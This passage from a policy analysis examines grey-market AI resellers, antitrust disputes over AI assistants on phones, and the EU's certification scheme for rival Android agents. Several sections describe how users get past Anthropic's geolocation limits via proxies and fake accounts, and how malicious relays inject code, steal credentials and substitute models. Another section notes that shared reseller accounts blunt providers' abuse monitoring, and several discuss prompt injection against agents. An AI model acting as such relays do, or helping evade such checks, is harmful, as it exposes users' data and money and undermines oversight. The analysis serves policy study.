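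The scientists didn't need much technical skill because, as Bao and colleagues note, they could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and internet addresses, and proxy servers that pass requests on. The trade has since become better organised. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy access to Claude abroad and redistribute it to customers in China. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that they operate openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and Telegram. Anthropic has responded with identity checks and better detection, and in February 2026 it described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

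These sellers also serve people who have legal access, and they undercut the official price, sometimes by 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that they do this partly by abusing free trials, routing requests through companies' unprotected customer-service bots, and sometimes paying with stolen credit cards.

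### What customers get from a reseller

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the best measurement of what unofficial resellers sell. It identified 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time the study came out.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 combinations. They sent each one questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The method wrongly flags about 3% of honest sellers, so false alarms would account for about one of the 11 at most. Two resellers that offered GPT-5 seemed to be supplying a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official GPT-5 price.

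Gemini 2.5 Flash performed much worse when bought from resellers, even though all three appeared to supply the real model. It answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% when the researchers bought it from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had reduced the amount of reasoning the model does to save money. Price had no detectable relation to quality.

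A reseller can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot. An agent sends the model a description of its task and receives instructions in return, such as a command to run or a button to press. The reseller can read and change all of this, and the agent cannot check that the instructions came from the model. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free services of this type. Nine inserted malicious code into the replies, 17 touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet.

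The researchers also set up badly secured relays as decoys, to see what an honest reseller might expose by buying capacity from a careless one. The decoys handled traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and picked up 99 passwords and keys. In 401 of those sessions, the user had already allowed the agent to run commands without asking. A consumer agent that handles email and shopping would expose home addresses, private messages and payment details in the same way. Some resellers also keep customers' conversations and sell them as training data for other AI models, according to Tom's Hardware.

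Resale also weakens abuse monitoring. OpenAI or Anthropic can ban a customer who plans a fraud, but if thousands of people share a reseller's accounts, the provider sees their requests mixed together and can ban only the account. The reseller can then move its customers to another account. If the reseller has substituted a different model, the original provider doesn't see the requests.

The clearest danger from the resellers is to their own users. They weren't always more willing than the official services to help with harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' safety tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers than directly from Google, while GPT-5-mini gave slightly more harmful answers through one of them.

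### When a block makes things worse

Whether a block reduces harm depends on how many people end up in the grey market. Suppose 10,000 people use unvetted agents, and 1% of them, or 100 people, come to harm in a year. A gatekeeper then blocks unvetted agents. Suppose the yearly rate of harm is 0.1% among people who use the vetted channel and 3% among those who use the grey market.

If 20% of the blocked users move to the grey market and the rest accept a vetted agent, 60 people are harmed in the grey market and eight in the vetted channel, so the total falls from 100 to 68. If 40% move, the figures are 120 and six, and the total rises from 100 to 126.

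Let *r* be the harm rate among users of the unvetted channel before the block, *v* the rate in the vetted channel, *g* the rate in the grey market, and *d* the share of blocked users who move to the grey market. The average harm rate after the block is *dg* + (1 − *d*)*v*. If *g* is higher than *v*, this is lower than *r* only when

*d* < (*r* − *v*) / (*g* − *v*).

In the example, the limit is 0.9 / 2.9, or about 31%. The table shows how the limit changes with the quality of vetting and the danger of the grey market when *r* is fixed at 1%.

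| Harm rate in the grey market | Limit if vetted agents harm 0.1% of users | Limit if vetted agents harm 0.5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 47% | 33% |
| 3% | 31% | 20% |
| 5% | 18% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

If the grey market is no riskier than the channel it replaces, the worst a block can do is fail to reduce harm, however many people evade it. A block can increase harm when it sends people from something moderately risky to something much riskier.

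The formula's result changes little whether the other users accept the approved option or stop using agents. If a fifth of the blocked users gave up agents, the limit in the example would rise only from 31% to 32%, because the vetted channel causes so little harm. But the users who stop lose whatever the agent did for them.

People who reach the same service through a VPN also drop out of the calculation, because their risk hasn't changed. An Italian who opened ChatGPT through a VPN in 2023 still had OpenAI's safeguards in place. The 31% limit then applies only to people whose behaviour changes. In the pornography study, 59 of every 100 hours stayed where they were. Of the other 41 or so, about half moved to non-complying sites and the rest stopped. Half is above the limit, so if the non-complying sites had been three times as harmful as Pornhub, the laws would have increased harm. Brown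 and colleagues didn't measure harm, so this example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't show whether the laws increased harm.

### Which of these numbers anyone knows

Nobody has measured any of the four for AI agents. The audits of agent skills come closest to measuring *r*, but they count malicious skills whether or not anyone installs them. Ordinary phone apps are better documented. In Google's 2018 data, the ratio of infection rates between phones that sideloaded and phones that didn't is nearly the same as the example's ratio of 1% to 0.1%. Google's rates would also give a limit of about 31% if the grey market were three times as risky as ordinary sideloading.

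For *g*, the audit by Liu, Shou and colleagues found that about 2% of the services inserted malicious code and 4% touched the planted credentials. The share of users affected could be far lower if most choose reputable services, or higher if the cheapest services attract the most customers. Someone who uses several services also faces the risk several times.

The most important unknown is *d*, and the studies seem to disagree about it. Most of the time Americans had spent on restricted pornography sites either continued through VPNs or moved to a competitor, and Chinese scientists adopted ChatGPT faster than scientists who could use it legally. Britons, however, completed 69 million age checks. The results are easier to reconcile when we compare the permitted options each group had. Pornhub gave adults in most of the affected states no legal access, and Chinese scientists had no comparable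 product for most of the period Bao and colleagues studied, while British adults only had to prove their age.

For most owners, a vetted-only phone would be closer to the British case than the Chinese one, because the approved list would presumably include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who want help with email would have little reason to look further, so *d* for them is probably well below 31%. It could rise if approved services cost much more than the resellers' versions, or if the list left out a popular product. Some people who could get an official app already use a modified one to avoid paying.

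People who want an agent to do something that every approved service refuses have no approved substitute, so most of the determined ones would move to unapproved services. But the harm they do falls on others, and a grey-market tool may be no more harmful in their hands than the one they lost. In that case *g* is close to *r*, and displacement cancels the benefit of the block without making matters worse. The exception is a block that drives them from a provider that was monitoring them to an open-weight model or a reseller that has quietly switched models.

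## What does gatekeeping cost in competition and control?

A phone that allowed only vetted agents would inconvenience few people if the approved list included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But Apple and Google would probably write that list, and each has its own assistant to promote. They could use a rule against dangerous agents to block a good one that competes with Siri or Gemini.

### One phone for each customer

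Scott Morton points out that phone owners generally "single-home", meaning they carry and use only one device. An AI company that Apple keeps off the iPhone can't make up the loss on Android, because Android's users are different people. Apple and Google compete hard to sell phones, but once someone has bought an iPhone, Apple alone sets the terms on which an AI company's app can reach that person.

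This lets each company favour its own product on a platform it controls, which is called self-preferencing. A security rule can serve that purpose. Suppose Google were considering a rule that would stop a rival agent from operating other apps. The rule would prevent $10 million of fraud a year, but users would lose $30 million worth of useful help. A neutral regulator would reject the rule because it would leave users $20 million worse off.

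The result would be different for Google. If it loses 20 cents in sales for every dollar its users lose, the rule costs it $4 million. If the users who switch to Gemini bring in $15 million, Google gains $11 million overall. It could justify the rule without lying, because the fraud is real.

Let *L* be the net loss to users from a rule, *p* the share of that loss the gatekeeper bears through lost sales, and *G* the gatekeeper's gain from steering users to its own service. The gatekeeper profits from the rule whenever *G* > *pL*. In the example, Google would profit from any rule that cost its users less than $75 million.

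### The precedent of search

Scott Morton thinks Google is repeating with Gemini what it did with its search engine. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches to be the default on Apple's devices, and required makers of certified Android phones to preinstall its search tool and put it on the home screen. Rivals received too few searches to learn from, so their products stayed worse and the defaults became harder to challenge.

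An assistant could gain the same kind of advantage. Google can learn from the questions and corrections of Gemini's users, and a rival without access to those users has less to learn from. Scott Morton fears the market could "tip", meaning one company gets so far ahead that the others can't catch up. Regulators in Europe and the United States spent more than a decade on Google's search business with little success, so she argues it's better to act before a monopoly forms.

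The comparison has limits, because Scott Morton accepts that AI services arguably face stronger competition today than search engines did when Google signed its early contracts, and ChatGPT became popular without being the default on any phone. This is less reassuring for agents, because an agent that fills a shopping cart on the phone needs functions that Google has kept for Gemini, while a chatbot needs only a text box.

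Scott Morton also writes that the United States has nothing comparable to the DMA. That is true of access to a phone's functions, but the ruling in the American search case against Google covers AI. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. Google can still pay for a default position if the contract isn't exclusive.

### Apple's deal for Gemini

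Apple was once the obvious check on Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini. Press reports put Apple's payment at about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton points out that this figure is not very informative, because Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search and could raise that sum to cancel out the charge for Gemini.

If the deal closed the iPhone to other AI companies, Google's technology would power the main assistant on nearly every phone in Europe. Few details are public, so Scott Morton doesn't claim that this has happened, but she wants the European Commission to investigate. She also argues that using another company's model doesn't exempt Apple from the DMA, so rival assistants are entitled to any phone function that Siri can use.

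Apple usually answers such demands by saying that opening its system would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton gives three reasons to reject this for AI: users are asking for a service that reads their email, Apple has in effect already given Google access, and Apple could set standards that outside companies must meet. The second reason is the weakest. She reports that Apple says it will use Gemini's parameters to answer a request and then discard the personal data, which is different from giving Google's service free access to the phone. The third is much stronger, because Apple already sets standards for every app in its store.

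### Security arguments in court

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has tested the security argument in court against Apple and Google. In August 2020 it added its own payment system to Fortnite in breach of their rules. Both companies removed the game, and Epic sued them.

Apple won most of the case that Epic brought against it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2021, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023, that Apple's control over installation made iPhones safer and gave buyers an alternative to Android's more open approach. Epic suggested that Apple could check apps through notarization, as it does on the Mac, and let other companies run stores, but the courts weren't convinced that this would protect users almost as well without adding significantly to Apple's costs. Apple has since had to run a similar system in the EU, so a court hearing the same argument now would have evidence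 that Epic lacked.

Apple lost on a narrower point. It had forbidden developers to tell customers about cheaper ways to pay outside the app, and the judge ordered it to stop. Apple then allowed links to outside payment options but charged up to 27% on the resulting sales and showed users a full-screen warning. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for wilfully disobeying the order. Internal messages showed employees choosing the wording of the warning partly because it sounded scary. The appeals court upheld the finding that December but left room for Apple to charge some commission.

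Google did worse in court, although Android is more open. A jury decided in December 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Google had always allowed sideloading, but Scott Morton cites the case as an example of a company making other routes technically available but practically useless. Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play. Google could run security checks on those stores, but the checks had to be comparable to those on Google Play's own apps, and Google had to prove they were strictly necessary if anyone challenged them. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would replace parts of the order.

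Japan's smartphone act, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and payment systems. The companies may still restrict these alternatives to protect security, privacy or children, but only if no less restrictive measure would work. Apple also lets iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to a voice assistant other than Siri.

Britain has relied on promises from Apple and Google. *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, describes both companies' commitments to review and rank apps fairly, avoid discriminating against apps that compete with their own, explain rejections, hear appeals and keep developers' data away from the teams that build competing apps. The commitments were due to start on 1 April 2026. The regulator accepted that Apple and Google already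 had procedures meant to ensure fairness, but found that many developers didn't trust those procedures and that some were reluctant to build products that would compete with Apple's or Google's.

Apple and Google will report how many apps they approve and reject, how long review takes, and how many complaints they receive. None of these figures separates out apps that compete with the platform's own. A store could reject 5% of apps overall and 50% of rival assistants without the totals showing anything unusual.

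### xAI against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots (Reuters, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone and offered no equivalent place to xAI's chatbot, Grok. The companies also accused Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in its store (Bonk, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*, 2026).

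Apple argued that the law didn't oblige it to work with every chatbot regardless of quality, privacy or safety. The argument looked stronger after January 2026, when Grok was producing sexual deepfakes and Apple threatened to remove it. But Apple had chosen ChatGPT long before that, so the deepfakes can't explain the original decision. Apple also had a commercial reason to limit the number of partners, because a place on the iPhone is worth more to a company that shares it with fewer rivals.

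No court will now decide whether Apple's reasons were genuine, because xAI dropped its claims against Apple in September 2026. xAI disclosed no terms and kept its claims against OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*). The Texas court then refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement because it wasn't relevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

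### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp gives AI assistants a way to reach people without going through the companies that control their phones, because an assistant that answers messages there doesn't need its own app or a wake word. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to it, which left only its own Meta AI.

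A WhatsApp spokesperson, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the company had excluded rival chatbots because they put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals for a fee. Charging would be a sensible way to manage real strain, but the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) concluded that, at first sight, the fee was in practice equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

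Meta objected to the order on commercial grounds. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for, and said it would appeal (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair objection to free access, but it doesn't justify a fee that keeps everyone out.

MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision, published in full in October, rejected the argument that technical pressures justified excluding rivals. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, had made a similar point in remarks published by the European Commission (2026), saying that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. Meta's systems had evidently coped until then, though that doesn't show they could handle much more traffic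 later.

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has yet to prove its case to the full standard. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, notes that the Commission will have to show that rivals can't do without WhatsApp, not just that they find it attractive. This will be easier to argue for a small newcomer than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI already reaches many Europeans through its own app.

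### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop for its user. On Amazon's site, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site where customers are logged in, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's agent did not identify itself and entered those parts of the site, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under anti-hacking laws.

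Amazon claimed that the agent exposed customers to cyberattacks. An agent that doesn't identify itself makes fraud harder to detect, because the shop can't tell a hijacked agent from a customer who has changed their mind. But Amazon sells AI agents too, and an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. According to a summary on Mondaq, Perplexity said that Amazon was suppressing a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling. An agent told to buy the cheapest batteries can ignore the sponsored products that a person scrolling through Amazon would see.

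Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. They also found the security evidence weak. Amazon's own expert reportedly couldn't fully reproduce the risks, and only one of those risks involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon's.

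Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, and the case goes back to the lower court (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit kept its decision narrow and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore act against customers who use Comet, though that would be awkward for a shop. It can't easily treat their agent's access as hacking.

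### Whose word to take

Apple and Google can reply that competition for customers makes them act in users' interests, because people who lose money to a bad agent may buy a different phone next time. In the hypothetical example, they would be arguing that *p* is high. Google would drop the rule only if it lost more than 75 cents for every dollar its users lost. A loss that large seems unlikely, because changing phones means replacing apps, accessories and habits, and few people would know that a better assistant had been kept out. Customers also put little pressure on a company over harm to other people, such as the classmate in a fake nude image.

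The complainants have interests too. Epic wanted to stop paying commission, xAI wanted Grok on more iPhones, and Perplexity's business depends on access to other companies' sites. Any of them would gain by describing a reasonable safety rule as an abuse. If Apple had removed Grok over the deepfakes, xAI could have cited the removal in its lawsuit as further suppression of a rival.

Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is sound. Two more useful tests are whether the gatekeeper's own assistant has to meet the same rule and whether a milder measure would give similar protection. Donato's order and the Japanese law both apply similar tests. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would pass more easily than its demand that they stay out of customers' accounts.

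### Removals at a government's request

Concentration also affects safety directly, because governments can put pressure on the same few companies. They have done so many times.

| Year | What disappeared | Where the pressure came from | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 674 VPN apps from Apple's store in China | Chinese government | No licence |
| 2019 | HKmap.live, which showed where police were during the Hong Kong protests, from Apple's store | Hong Kong police and Chinese state media | People were using it to target police |
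| 2021 | An app by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny that recommended candidates, from both stores in Russia | Russian government, which threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff | Illegal election activity |
| 2023 | More than 100 apps similar to ChatGPT from Apple's store in China | Chinese government | No licence for generative AI |
| 2024 | WhatsApp and Threads from Apple's store in China | China's internet regulator | National security |
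| 2025 | TikTok from both US stores, for almost four weeks | A law passed by Congress | Chinese ownership |
| 2025 | ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration officers, from Apple's store | US Justice Department | Risk to officers |

Five of the seven cases involve only Apple, partly because Google doesn't run its store in China. Apple's transparency report for 2022 lists 1,474 apps removed at governments' request, 1,435 of them in China. Not all of those removals were political, since China also requires licences for ordinary products such as games.

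In Hong Kong and in the ICEBlock case, Apple cited its own safety and content rules to justify removing an app. Those rules exist for good reasons, and officers may have been at risk. But a broad safety rule lets a company give in to a government without a court order, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company acted because of the risk or the pressure.

The effect of removing an app from a store depends on whether people can install it another way. Russians with Android phones could still sideload the Navalny app, while iPhone owners who hadn't already installed it had no comparable route. A vetted-only phone would put everyone in the iPhone owners' position. A government that objected to an agent explaining how to get round censorship, or helping to organise a protest, would need to persuade only two companies to remove it. Developer verification would also create a record of who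 made each app, which a government could demand.

### One gate, one failure

A single security check can also fail by accident and disrupt the computers that depend on it. On 12 November 2020, the Apple server that Macs contact to check developers' certificates slowed down, and owners in many countries couldn't open apps.

Suppose one store serves everybody and has a 1% chance each year of approving a popular agent with a disastrous flaw. If ten independent stores each had a tenth of the users and the same error rate, the chance that at least one of them would make the mistake in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Failures would be more frequent, but most would reach only a tenth of the users, so the average number of people exposed would be the same. But when one of the ten stores failed, there would be time to warn the other stores' users.

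The advantage shrinks if the stores aren't independent, for example because they use the same scanner. Criminals will also look for the store with the weakest checks. Apple's deal with Google reduces independence between assistants in a similar way. If Siri and Gemini rest on closely related models, a prompt injection that works on one is more likely to work on the other, and together they cover nearly every phone.

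Defenders of the present arrangement reply that two large companies are easier to hold to account than hundreds of small ones. San Francisco's city attorney could write to Apple and Google about nudification apps and get some removed within weeks. Japan's act is easier to enforce because it applies to only two companies, both of which can pay fines and have offices that regulators can visit. The British regulator also has to monitor only two companies' promises. If there were a hundred stores, a regulator would struggle even to find out who was responsible for some of them.

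This is true, and it also made the removals in the table easy. Russia could threaten local staff because Apple and Google had offices there. Countries differ in how far a developer can contest a removal request. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued US officials in December 2025 on free-speech grounds. The developers of the VPN apps that Apple removed in China had little prospect of doing the same there.

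## Can safety vetting be separated from the platform's owner?

Apple and Google own the platforms and also decide which software on them is safe, so a government that wants an app removed has to persuade only two companies. Someone else could make the safety decisions, and the EU has begun to try this on Android. The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to open 11 Android functions to rival assistants, and it gives independent certifiers a part in deciding which rivals are safe enough to use the five most sensitive ones. Nobody can apply for certification until May 2027, so only the design can be assessed for now.

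### What Google has to open

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that Android controls, equal to what Google's own services get. The European Commission estimates that around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and most of them carry no other phone.

Under the article's one defence, a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the "integrity" of its operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. Much of the dispute over vetting is about how much "integrity" covers.

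The Commission can spell out what such a general duty means for one company through six-month specification proceedings. It opened proceedings for Google on 27 January, sent the company draft measures on 27 April, and took comments until 13 May. The final measures are binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), such proceedings don't assess whether a company has broken the law, so they can't end in a fine.

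| Function | What a rival assistant could do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Answer to its own name, even when the screen is off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context awareness | Make suggestions unprompted, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
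| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions inside apps | Call actions that apps declare, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate another app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Android's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
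| Its own on-device models | Install and run models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background running | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The user must consent before an assistant gets any of these functions. Google must provide them on every manufacturer's Android phones, and it can't require a rival to become the phone's default assistant first. When Google improves a function for Gemini, it must give rivals the improvement at the same time.

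The list is long because every stage of a task has to work for an assistant to complete it. An assistant that responds to its wake word but can't act inside the supermarket's app is no use for buying groceries. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, a legal commentary on the April draft, points out that covering every stage makes it harder for Google to open one stage to rivals and block them at another.

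### From consent to certification

The April draft had no certification scheme. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes equal access for all apps, without extra settings or friction for the user. Google could still have verified developers, but only under tight conditions. According to a submission by Apple (2026), neutral third parties had to do the checks, Google's own services had to undergo them too, and they could apply only to apps from Google Play.

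The final decision added a certification step for five functions. Independent certifiers, called trusted certification authorities in the measures, handle this step, and Google can't attach commercial requirements to it.

Suppose a small European company makes a shopping assistant that fills carts through screen automation. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, and the company can comment on them. The final terms are due by 1 May, when applications open. If the company applies that day, Google must answer within four weeks, by 29 May. Android must offer the function by 1 August, so a company that fails has about nine weeks to fix the problem and reapply before rivals can launch. The only later deadline is August 2028, by which Google must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

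Google can temporarily suspend an approved assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), which quotes the published measures at length. Developers can appeal.

The dates could still change because Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google says the decision would weaken privacy safeguards and create new security risks. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless the court orders otherwise.

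A criminal who couldn't get an agent certified could still use the older method of persuading people to sideload it and grant it Android's accessibility permission, except where Google blocks such installs, as it does in Singapore. The scheme is therefore better at controlling which honest rivals get good access to the phone than at keeping out criminals' agents.

### Conditions that somebody has to test

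The measures require Google's criteria to be transparent, objective and precise, but some of the conditions Google may include do not yet meet any of these requirements. According to Kluwer's commentary, these conditions cannot be tested the way a permission or a software interface can. This criticism is fair for some of them but too pessimistic for others.

| Condition | What a certifier could check | Difficulty |
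|---|---|---|
| "Advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on a user's intent | Its success rate on a fixed set of tasks | Measures ability, and says little about safety |
| "Adequately hardened against key agentic risks" | How often prompt injection and similar attacks succeed | Means nothing until somebody chooses the attacks and a pass mark |
| "Remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" | Staff, subscriptions, and how quickly it fixed past flaws | Easy to satisfy on paper |
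| Policies and processes to monitor the assistant's resilience | Documents, and records showing that people follow them | Favours companies with compliance departments |

The reasoning condition is useful because it tests ability, which would keep games out. Apple had complained that under the draft a simple game could have requested control of other apps. The condition might also exclude a modest tool that does one job well, though the measures include a separate category for services that aren't AI assistants.

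The hardening condition matters most for users, and a certifier could make it precise by, for example, running 1,000 attacks and allowing at most ten to succeed. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% (the share of attacks that succeed) would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 1% of the time. An agent at exactly 1% would pass 58% of the time, so its result would be mostly luck. Such a test would separate good agents from bad ones quite reliably and give a refused developer a specific result to appeal. Like any red-team test, it would need new attacks regularly.

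The last two conditions depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and the record of self-reporting is poor. Apple cites a 2023 Mozilla study that compared popular Google Play apps' data-safety labels with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for about 80% of the apps. A certifier who only collected policies would probably do no better. The certifier could also ask for the dates on which a company learned of its last few flaws and fixed them, which would be harder to fake.

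The Commission's explanation of the decision sets a four-week limit for assessing a service but gives no rule for model updates. If a company released a new model every three months and had to wait four weeks for each approval, its users would be a version behind for nearly a third of the year, while Google could update Gemini whenever it liked. If updates needed no approval, the certificate would soon describe a product that no longer exists. Testing smaller changes for less time, as a store could do for its own approvals, would avoid most of both problems.

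### Does Google have too much control, or too little?

Kluwer's main criticism is that the Commission has given gatekeepers back a power it recently took away. In a similar decision in March 2025, about how Apple must open iPhones to other companies' devices, the Commission declared that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also held that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as grounds for refusing access but had settled on integrity alone. A gatekeeper couldn't refuse outsiders just because it didn't trust them, since nobody else can verify trust.

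Several of the new conditions come close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer. The five restricted functions are also the most commercially important, because they let an assistant understand what its user is doing and act on it. Without them, a rival waiting for a certificate can't match Gemini.

Kluwer suggests that the Commission may see agents as a different order of risk from headphones and watches. That seems the likelier explanation, and a reasonable one, because an agent, unlike a badly made headphone, could empty a bank account. But the Commission then needs to explain why security counts as integrity for Android and not for iOS, and the General Court may well ask it to.

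Google makes the opposite complaint. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), writing as the heads of Android security, object that outside certifiers could approve apps for restricted functions with no oversight by Google or phone makers. They call certification without strong enforcement by the platform "mere security theater" and want Google to keep the final say on approval, suspension and revocation.

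This differs from Kluwer's reading, in which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Both accounts of approval can be right if Google chooses the certifiers but can't overrule them on a particular app. The accounts of revocation are harder to reconcile, and the terms Google publishes in 2027 will have to settle the question. If Kluwer is right, a developer that Google has suspended would appeal to a body that Google picked.

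The stronger of Google's two other objections about gaps in the scheme is that ambient data isn't on the restricted list, so Google would have to give any app the user allows the same live access to the microphone, camera and screen that its own services have. Microphone access is more useful for spying than access to the brightness setting, yet only the brightness setting requires a certificate. The Commission answers that apps would have to meet the same consent and awareness conditions as Google, but those conditions protect users only as well as consent does.

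Kleidermacher and Liderman also say the decision requires a way for users to bypass certification and give screen automation to any app, though the Commission's explanation doesn't mention this. If the bypass exists, it isn't necessarily the gift to scammers that Google calls it, because Google has built a similar bypass for unregistered apps, the advanced flow, which has a 24-hour wait. The same wait would suit screen automation, but the decision forbids unnecessary friction, and Google and the Commission may disagree about whether the wait is necessary.

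Twelve security specialists signed Google's post. Several work for firms that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB, which would presumably gain work from a demanding scheme. The signatories endorsed closer consultation with security experts, but did not endorse giving Google the final say.

Outsiders will struggle to see how Google uses whatever control it has. The draft measures would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Under the final measures, Google must do this automatically only for the final report on each function, and for other reports when the Commission asks. The Commission also replaced several demands for specific software interfaces, which rivals could have tested themselves, with requirements about results. Rivals will notice if their assistants work badly, but they will have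 less evidence of why.

### Apple's alternative

In its submission of 13 May, Apple objected to the draft's reliance on consent screens, arguing that tapping "Allow" doesn't stop a malicious app from recording a conversation. It cited a survey of 205 people who decided which data an AI agent could have. None granted the right permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When the agent wrongly claimed to need some data, 78.2% went along with it. People may be more careful with their own phones than in a survey, but that is unlikely to explain error rates this high.

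Apple's second argument is that the person who consents doesn't carry all the risk. A hijacked assistant can send convincing messages to everyone its user knows, and those people never consented to that risk.

Apple proposed a trusted agent inside the operating system instead of direct access for rivals. In the grocery example, ChatGPT would pass on the user's request in ordinary language. The system's agent would open the supermarket's app, leave out anything sensitive on the screen, check that the action matched the request, and ask for confirmation before paying. ChatGPT would get the result without access to the screen. Small developers would not have to build their own screen automation.

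This would reduce what a dishonest assistant could steal, and it needs no certifier. It wouldn't eliminate prompt injection, because the system's agent would still read the supermarket's pages and any instructions hidden in them. One carefully defended agent is probably safer than dozens of uneven ones, although a flaw in it would affect every assistant on the phone.

The proposal would harm competition. The platform's owner would do part of its rivals' work instead of only examining them. If the system's agent were slow or clumsy, ChatGPT would seem slow or clumsy too. The owner would also see every task that rivals' customers requested. Apple promises rivals equivalent ways to start their assistants and equivalent screen features, but not that Siri would have to send its own requests through the same agent. That promise would make the proposal much more attractive, because any weakness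 Apple left in the agent would also affect Siri.

Apple's comments were about the April draft, and the certification scheme answers some of them. Apple also has a stake in the outcome because, although the decision doesn't bind it, Article 6(7) does, and it told the Commission that it isn't prepared to accept the same risks on iOS.

### Tiers of access

*The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 briefing from EPICENTER, a network of European free-market think tanks, proposed something closer to what the Commission eventually did. Every app would have open access at the ordinary app level, but only services certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, would get deep system access.

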